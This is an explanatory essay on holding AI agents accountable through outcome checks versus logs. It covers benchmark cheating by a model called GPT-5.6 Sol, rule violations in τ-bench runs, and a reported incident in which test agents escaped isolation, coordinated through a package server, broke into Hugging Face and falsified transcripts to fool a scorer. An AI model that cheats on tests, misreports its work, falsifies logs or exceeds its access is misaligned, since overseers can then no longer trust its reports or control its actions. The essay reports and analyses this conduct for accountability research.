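τ-bench, from the company Sierra, is a widely used customer-service benchmark. An AI model plays a customer who wants to change a flight, for example, and the agent has to help while following the airline's written policy. A later version, τ²-bench, also checks what the agent finally tells the customer.

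*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which a customer has seven reservations and suspects some are mistakes. The agent finds the clashing flights and cancels the two reservations she chooses. The run gets full marks because the database ends in the correct state. But the agent repeatedly breaks its instructions by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

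A similar script for the insurer's agent would confirm that the claimant received €1,900. It would pass the run in which the agent also opened 40 unrelated files.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, on software tasks. The result was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

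These hours describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model worked. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, researchers fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. A curve of this kind has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

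METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

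| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

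An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a time horizon of about 10 hours. If the tester then recounts some failures as successes, which raises the pass rate on 16-hour tasks to 70%, the horizon becomes about 91 hours, far longer than any task the model attempted.

A script that looked only at results would have produced the highest estimate. The lowest estimate is probably the most useful of the three, because a customer's software project has no hidden answer for the model to find. But it could be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success, or too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark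 scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's recorded reasoning, but the company's communications and legal teams had to approve the published findings. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

There are other cases like Sol's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating, such as hacking the evaluation. Agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

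Cheating also makes close rankings hard to interpret. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for the previous OpenAI model. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that Sol sometimes cheated on tasks. Without the logs, nobody can tell whether cheating accounts for the 0.8-point lead.

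A log with no visible cheating also doesn't prove that the agent didn't cheat. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train Sol against its recorded reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### Rule-breaking in runs that passed

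METR looked for cheating, but an agent can also break the customer's or employer's rules while completing a task honestly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) rescored τ-bench runs by three models. A run kept its pass only if the agent also met six conditions: it followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, had done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

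| Model and tasks | Passed the outcome check | Also met all six conditions | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The rescoring also changed a ranking. Mistral's model scored higher than Kimi on retail tasks under the outcome check, but lower once the other conditions applied. Reliability fell even further. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

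An AI judge found the violations, and the researchers then read all 131 flagged airline runs. They agreed with the judge in 94% to 95% of cases, so false alarms explain little of the result. However, this check could not reveal violations the judge had missed. The judge was GPT-5, which also had the fewest violations of any model, and the researchers did not test whether it was lenient toward its own runs.

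Cao and colleagues present the results as a reason to examine procedure, but many of the violations are also bad outcomes for the customer. In the airline runs, false statements about policy, data or the agent's own actions made up 54% to 69% of the violations, depending on the model. Mistral's model made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details. Only 24% to 35% of the violations were actions that broke company policy. A customer who receives a false refund figure has a bad outcome even when the database is correct. A more thorough outcome check could have caught some of these errors by comparing the agent's messages with the database.

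Sharma and colleagues report an even higher rate, but for less serious violations. They built AgentPex, a program that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses an AI model to check the log against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation across all of the model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which does not necessarily harm anyone.

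The comparison of models is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each passed between 38% and 41% of the tasks, but only o4-mini skipped required identity checks before changing customers' accounts, and it did so seven times. The overall scores don't show this difference, which would matter to a company choosing between the models.

These rates therefore measure different problems. Cao and colleagues count a misleading sentence and a forbidden refund equally, and suggest weighting violations by risk in future. The models in both studies are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents break rules.

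*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents under common conditions, gives examples of agents breaking rules in runs they passed, but not how often this happened. The team carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and used an AI tool to examine 1,634 logs from three of the nine benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents wrote fixed answers into their code so that it would pass the tests. Elsewhere, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. On two benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of the tasks they failed.

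### Outcome checks that fail good work

Logs can also show that an agent deserved a better score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors.

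The researchers measured how often 13 models succeeded in all five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% after they removed the 25 faulty ones, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers used very low success rates as one sign of a faulty task. However, they also checked each task by hand and did not remove any because of low scores alone.

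Grading errors can also affect comparisons between agents. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced an apparent weakness of general-purpose agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to its grader. Separately, correcting τ²-bench's grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The researchers found the errors in published files without running any agents, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the three that involved their leaderboard.

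### The case for judging results

Once written, an outcome check costs almost nothing to run. AgentPex takes 139 seconds and costs about two cents per run, which is cheap for short customer-service conversations. But logs can be far longer, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having the best models read million-token logs several times can be too expensive. They still expect to learn more from reading a small set of logs closely than from paying for more runs.

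Results are also harder to dispute when the goal is fully specified. If the task is to cancel two particular reservations, anyone can check whether the agent cancelled them and left the others alone. Whether the agent was careful enough depends on the judge. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much AgentPex's scores would change if it scored the same log again.

Reading a log can also miss a wrong result. One AgentPex score measures whether the agent follows the rules on what it tells the customer. At the threshold the researchers report, this score flagged only 48% of the runs that had failed the outcome check. Some database errors do not appear in the conversation. An agent's own report may also mislead, because agents sometimes claim to have completed a task when they have not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success". Checking the database can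 catch it.

Another argument for outcome checks is that they leave the agent free to choose its method. Some agents in Sharma and colleagues' tests broke a rule by adding up prices without the required calculator tool. If the sum is correct, it is hard to say what harm this did. In the seven-reservation run, AgentPex also marked down the agent for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan AgentPex had generated, so the agent lost marks partly for departing from another model's plan.

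Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in practice. An agent that succeeds through a shortcut may fail when the shortcut is unavailable. This is a strong reason to read logs when deciding whether to deploy an agent, but a weaker one after deployment, when the claimant has either received her €1,900 or not.

Outcome checks can also penalise agents for using unusual methods. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose designers had overlooked a legitimate way to help the customer. When the agent used it, the database check penalised a change that another part of the scoring correctly accepted.

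### What a better outcome check could catch

Designers can improve an outcome check by making it inspect more of what the agent leaves behind. How much this helps depends on the type of harm.

| What the agent does | Could a better outcome check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Changes another customer's address | Yes, by comparing the whole database |
| Sends the claimant a false statement | Yes, by comparing the email with the records |
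| Writes fixed answers into a program | Usually, by testing the program on new inputs |
| Copies a correct program from hidden source code | No, because the copy works |
| Raises its own payment limit, then restores it | No, because the final setting is correct |
| Skips an identity check on a genuine customer | No, because the result is the same |
| Opens 40 unrelated files | No, because reading changes nothing |

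Comparing the whole database would catch side effects on other records, but it needs an accurate list of permitted changes. Without one, the test would have the same flaw that Cao and colleagues found in τ-bench.

The limit on detecting file reads follows from the way they model an agent's actions. In simplified notation, let E_t be the state of the database at step t and W_t the changes the agent makes at that step. The next state is

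E_(t+1) = T(E_t, W_t)

where T is the rule for applying the changes. What the agent reads does not appear in the formula. Two runs that start from the same state and make the same changes therefore end in the same state, even if one agent opened a single file and the other opened 41. No script that inspects only the final state can tell them apart, however thorough it is, unless the designers make the database keep a count of the files opened.

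Outcome checks are also easier to build for tests than for daily work. The 93 τ²-bench tasks that Sharma and colleagues used came with 1,145 handwritten criteria, or about 12 per task. The insurer has no such criteria for its 5,000 claims a year, so to check whether the agent paid the right amount, somebody has to work out independently what each customer was due.

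## Investigations of real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. A week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery of whose agents they were. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since published separate accounts based on different records. Comparing the accounts gives some idea of what an investigator can establish from each kind of record.

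### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible, although the test's designers did not intend this. OpenAI says in its incident report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

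OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but gave them access to an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents found they could use this server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

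| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the package server offline and starts to rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and shares them on the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
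| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues publish their findings |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's staff followed the evidence to an outside account where agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the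 OpenAI accidental attack*, tells much the same story, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

The result of the attack would probably not have revealed it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, so ordinary users had nothing to notice. The company discovered the attack because an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. The result would not have identified OpenAI either. Identifying it required comparing two companies' records, which OpenAI did only after its agents had attacked OpenAI as well.

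Once the companies had matched their evidence, holding OpenAI responsible did not require knowing which agent did what. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the United States was not charging the company under its computer crime law. He could raise that question knowing that OpenAI was the company involved, without knowing how 700 agents divided the work.

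### Who had which records

| Investigator | Main records | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own system logs, and agents' logs from a third party's machine | What the agents did to its systems and which data they reached |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts with their reasoning, the package server's files and its own security alerts | Whose agents they were, how they got out and which warnings its staff had received |
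| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board | How the agents worked together and what reasons they gave |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related activity between 9 and 13 July. To do this, it needed the agents' logs as well as its own. The agents had taken control of a customer's sandbox (a machine for running code in isolation) at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, then matched the commands in them with events in its own systems.

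Records at both ends of a request make this kind of cross-check possible, but nobody had planned this one. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI owned the sandbox, and the logs there survived by luck. The count of 17,600 includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the full number may be higher.

The logs were too long for people to read quickly, and the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure gives no estimate of how often the model was wrong.

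OpenAI's records made it possible to trace the attack from one agent to the next. On 9 July, an agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the other agents for credentials. Another agent found some the next day, and on 11 July it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

None of these steps was clearly the decisive one. Several agents were looking for credentials, and others soon repeated the method for reading private files, so if any one agent had stopped, another would probably have taken its place. A person's decision to resume the tests on 7 July is a better candidate.

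### Conflicting accounts of the motive

Hugging Face reasonably concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion after reading the agents' reasoning. They think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their answers. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other attempts were the main reason for about 30%.

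Most of these agents therefore had both motives. A record of another agent's attempt could contain an answer to copy, or clues about how the scorer had marked that attempt. Hugging Face's log would show the same download either way.

The most persuasive evidence for the scorer explanation is that the agents already had little need to steal the answers. Days before the attack, within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They wanted to know how this check worked so that they could fool it.

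The agents also discussed the flags on the message board, so this evidence does not depend entirely on their reasoning. Someone with OpenAI's records of what the agents sent and received might have guessed the motive without reading any of the reasoning. Hugging Face had neither the reasoning nor a record of the early events. Its mistake, if it was one, illustrates the risk of holding only part of a trace as much as the risk of recording actions without reasons.

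Access to the agents' reasoning did not produce agreement either. OpenAI, which had the most access, reported that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which is closer to Hugging Face's account. Wijk and colleagues admit that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the model's classifications in detail. The scorer explanation seems more likely, mainly because of the flags, but the 60% figure is a rough estimate.

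The agents' motive matters more for prevention than for compensation, because Hugging Face's losses are the same whichever motive they had. If agents are looking for solutions, a company can keep the solutions somewhere safer. If they are trying to fool a scorer because their task is impossible, removing impossible tasks should help more. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model has solved.

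The Hugging Face incident raises problems for both approaches to accountability. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI never used a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Checking the result would have given full marks to agents that cheated. But the agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they expected their steps to be checked, and they put a great deal of effort into making their record look acceptable rather than following the rules.

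One incident cannot show how often this would happen. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. Still, anyone who plans to judge agents by their logs should expect some to try to alter the logs.

### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. These entries showed the agent doing one thing when it had done another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They did not find an agent that had used it extensively to reach a further goal.

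The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the AI model that searched the transcripts found 96 with clear evidence of falsification but missed several cases that the investigators knew of. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and a looser definition gave an estimate of about 50%.

As far as the investigators could tell, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They often described the plan explicitly in their reasoning, which they made no attempt to hide, and their preparations stayed visible in the transcripts. A model that concealed both would be much harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no evidence, but they think it unlikely that this happened here, because they would have expected to see some moderately sophisticated attempts as well.

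OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, in which none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scorer would have read similar transcripts. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log. Comparing the transcripts with the monitors' logs would settle the matter.

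A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because the entries were false from the start. Hugging Face's own logs were the better safeguard in the attack on the company, but they were not completely secure, since the agents had gained control of some of its machines.

The agents' machines sometimes restarted and lost records of recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity.

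### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for the data they wanted. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way could easily exaggerate how many agents took part. After the investigators pointed out that the sample was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts covering almost every agent that had used the message board.

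OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. OpenAI also suggested other changes, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted.

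The investigators also relied on AI for most of the reading, because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

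The reports differ even on simple facts. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says it found 14. The difference has little effect on the story, but it shows that having the log does not guarantee a correct count.

The obvious criticism of these terms is that investigators who need a company's permission have a reason to be gentle with it, and Wijk and colleagues largely concede this. They write that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and removals. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted model access worth about $400,000 to do the work.

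They reply that they stand by their main claims, and that OpenAI answered questions freely and supplied more data when they asked. They hope other companies will follow its example. The report itself gives some support for this, since it includes the falsified transcripts and an account of the motive that differs from OpenAI's. Investigators who had simply accepted the company's version would be unlikely to report either.

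The restricted scope is a more serious weakness for accountability. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and its agreement with the investigators limited them to seven questions, almost all about the agents and their test. The investigators could examine the agents' actions in great detail, but they could not examine the actions of OpenAI's employees. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the company's own investigation, or whether the incident was part of a pattern.

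The public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, its on-call staff linked an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. By 6 July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know that the message board mattered. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, but its role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

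The June alert is also a reason to be cautious about more logging as a remedy. OpenAI had a relevant alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. The company says the software it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack, but a more detailed record would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

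### Three shorter cases

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government in September. If the agents only looked at information, the result would probably not have revealed the access or who was responsible. The portal's log might show an unusual visitor, but agents can connect through other people's machines, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's records would identify them more reliably. Better records could have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but they would not have shortened the delay between OpenAI knowing and telling the government. A duty to report would address that delay.

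The attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, is different because outside researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents. They could see the attack and clues to its author, but their attribution is an inference until somebody compares it with the operator's records. OpenAI's report describes agents using a Ruby package to take over the company's own package server on 13 July, which makes the attribution somewhat more plausible but does not confirm it.

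In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. The source was fairly easy to identify because the agent and the systems belonged to the same company. Anyone who came across the data could also have discovered the exposure without a log of the agent's steps. The harm is harder to judge from the result, because data that nobody opened caused much less damage than data that someone copied. Meta could distinguish these cases only with a record of who opened the data. It would be answerable in both, but it would need that record to know whom to warn.

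### The incidents nobody found

All of these cases became public because somebody noticed them, so they cannot show how often agents cause harm that goes unnoticed. They may also make logging look more useful than it is, because there are few reports about incidents in which investigators had no detailed records.

A count of such reports could be misleading. Suppose that two groups of companies each have 100 incidents, and that the group with good logs discovers 50 of them while the group with poor logs discovers five. If every company publishes what it finds, 50 of the 55 reports, or 91%, will come from companies with good logs. A reader who saw only the reports might conclude that companies with good logs have more incidents.

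If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI, people might still not know who was responsible for the Hugging Face case. The public might also never have learned of an earlier episode. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there to reach the internet. OpenAI includes this episode in its report as background and has found no evidence connecting it to the July attack.

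A company can roughly estimate how many incidents it misses by staging some itself. If its staff find 15 of 20 staged incidents, their detection rate is 75%. If they also find 30 real incidents over the same period, the true number would be about 40. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to find as staged ones, which is doubtful when agents are trying to falsify their records. OpenAI plans to use decoys and automated tests to check its monitoring. Outsiders would learn more about missed incidents if it published the detection rates than if it published another detailed account of an incident that was caught.

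## What deployed agents record and what recording costs

OpenAI could trace the attack on Hugging Face because it had kept its agents' transcripts. Nobody seems to know how many other companies keep such records. Outsiders mostly see only what a company says about its product.

### What products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public documents left it unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

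These figures describe what users can see, which may differ from what companies keep. A developer may store full transcripts but show users a summary, or show a full trace and delete it the next day. The reviewers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. They chose prominent products and left out tools that companies build for internal use, so an insurer's own claims agent would not have qualified.

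The index has more information on whether a website can tell whose agent has visited it. Seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which lets the receiving site verify where they came from. A service may therefore be unable to identify the operators of most agents that use it, even if its logs are perfect.

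Surveys of companies help less, and none with a published sampling method appears to have measured how companies log their agents. On the use of agents, Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, which found in June and July 2025 that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with them. They don't explain how McKinsey chose the companies or who paid for the survey, and they warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

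Nian and colleagues argue that public agent software is "audit-blind". An automated scan of the code of six well-known open-source projects reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model writes without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that software with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

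That may be true, but the scan measured security, not logging. An agent with an unchecked tool could delete the wrong files while a separate gateway recorded the deletion accurately. Security affects logging more directly where an attacker could take over the machine that holds the log. The findings are also automated warnings, only 134 of which were in the scanning program's highest confidence tier. At least one of the six projects, MLAgentBench, is a research benchmark that no business would deploy.

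### Delay

A gateway that records each tool call before it happens delays the agent. Nian and colleagues report this delay for Aegis, the gateway described earlier, over 1,000 consecutive calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. Language models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% to even a fast response.

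If an agent's run has 60 steps with one tool call each, the gateway would add about half a second to the minute or more that the run already takes.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, or six of them. If such errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless 60-step run is

1 − 0.988^60 ≈ 52%

The company would face about 7,200 false alarms a day. If the gateway held each flagged call until a person approved it, about half of all harmless runs would have to wait. The estimate is rough, because six errors in 500 calls are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%, and real errors would probably cluster in certain kinds of call. The delays come from blocking actions, so a gateway that only recorded flagged calls would never interrupt a run.

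### Storage

If the record of each step takes 20 KB, the company produces 12 GB of logs a day (10,000 × 60 × 20 KB), or about 4.4 TB a year.

The company pays to store the logs and to index them, which means organising them so that staff can search them quickly. Prices depend on the provider and the contract, but suppose storage costs €0.02 per GB per month and indexing costs €0.50 per GB. Keeping the most recent year of logs would then cost about €1,050 a year, and indexing them about €2,190. Together that is less than a tenth of a cent per run, and it would still be under a cent at ten times these prices.

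The design of the log can change the bill far more than the price can. Agent software often sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If each step adds 20 KB and the log saves the model's full input every time, the record of step 1 takes 20 KB, the record of step 2 takes 40 KB, and so on up to 1,200 KB. A run then takes up

20 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 36,600 KB

instead of 1,200 KB. The company would produce 366 GB a day and pay almost €99,000 a year. It can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and referring back to it.

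### Review

Storing a log costs little compared with paying people to read it. At one action a minute, one person would need about 37 eight-hour working days to read the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed. At the same rate, the invented company would need 1,250 full-time readers to keep up with its 600,000 steps a day.

AI models can do most of the reading. AgentPex, the log checker that Sharma and colleagues built, costs about two cents a run, or €200 a day for 10,000 runs. That is more than 20 times the cost of storage and indexing under the assumptions above, and longer logs would cost more to check. AgentPex takes 139 seconds per run, so the company would also need about 16 copies working around the clock.

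Automated reviewers also miss things, as the experiments on failed runs and the search of OpenAI's transcripts show. Neither shows what share of serious violations a reviewer would miss in everyday use, which would depend on the agent and its rules.

False alarms matter too. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 runs contain a serious violation. An AI reviewer catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound runs. Staff receive 575 flagged runs, only 14% of which contain a violation, and 20 violations go unnoticed. If staff spend ten minutes on each flagged run and cost €40 an hour, the day's costs are as follows.

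| Cost | Assumption | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One year of logs at €0.02 per GB per month | €3 |
| Indexing | 12 GB at €0.50 per GB | €6 |
| AI review | 10,000 runs at €0.02 | €200 |
| Staff time | 575 flagged runs at ten minutes each | €3,830 |

Staff costs are so much larger than the other costs that deleting logs early would save almost nothing. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save about €2,640 a day.

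### Coordination

Joining logs takes a lot of work when companies have not agreed on common fields and identifiers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) repeats a 2016 warning that translating records into one format is prone to error, and that staff may have to match records by hand or be unable to match them at all. An insurer and its vendor that shared only dates and amounts would have this problem whenever two receipts for €190 arrived on the same day.

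Clocks also have to agree. In the insurance run, the agent requested the receipt reading at 10:02:05 and the payment at 10:02:14. If the vendor's clock were ten seconds fast, its log would show the reading at 10:02:15 or later, after the payment that relied on it.

The number of agreements grows quickly when companies make them in pairs. Ten companies would need 45 (10 × 9 / 2). A shared archive would need only ten, but the companies would then have to agree on who runs it, who may search it and who pays. The protocols that agents use to connect do not settle these questions. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, but a company can support it without sharing any logs.

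### The cost of judging results

Checking results can be much cheaper than reading logs. Rechecking the results of 100 runs a day, at ten minutes each, would cost the invented company about €670, while reading the same 100 logs at one step a minute would cost €4,000. But a person can check a result in ten minutes only if the right answer is easy to establish, and a 1% sample will usually miss rare errors. If one run a day causes serious harm, there is a 99% chance that the day's sample will not include it.

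Disputes also cost money. If 50 customers complain each day and each complaint takes two hours of staff time, the company spends €4,000 a day, about the same as the logging costs in the table. A company without records may also have to pay doubtful claims because it cannot show what its agent did. If staff opened the log only when a customer complained, and it halved the time per complaint, it would save €2,000 a day and cost €9 to store and index. The halving is an assumption, but a far smaller saving would still cover the cost of storage.

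Companies can insure against liability, but the premium has to cover the insurer's expenses as well as the expected claims. If an insurer expects to pay out €100,000 a year and adds 40% for expenses, the company pays €140,000. A company that keeps a good log might get a discount, but there appear to be no published figures on how large it would be for companies that use agents.

Judging results also means waiting for harm. In the earlier example, 100 customers a year each receive €1,710 too little, and 10% of them complain. On average, the first complaint comes after about five weeks, when ten customers have lost a total of €17,100. The insurer can repay that money, but it cannot undo a disclosure of medical records. Nobody may ever complain about the 40 opened files.

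### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a long-running system in US securities markets, joins step records from different companies. It follows orders for shares and options from the moment they originate. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC required its creation after the "flash crash" of 2010, when almost $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared within minutes. Regulators already had records from individual exchanges and brokers, but combining them was slow and prone to error, and no single source followed an order across markets.

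The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024.

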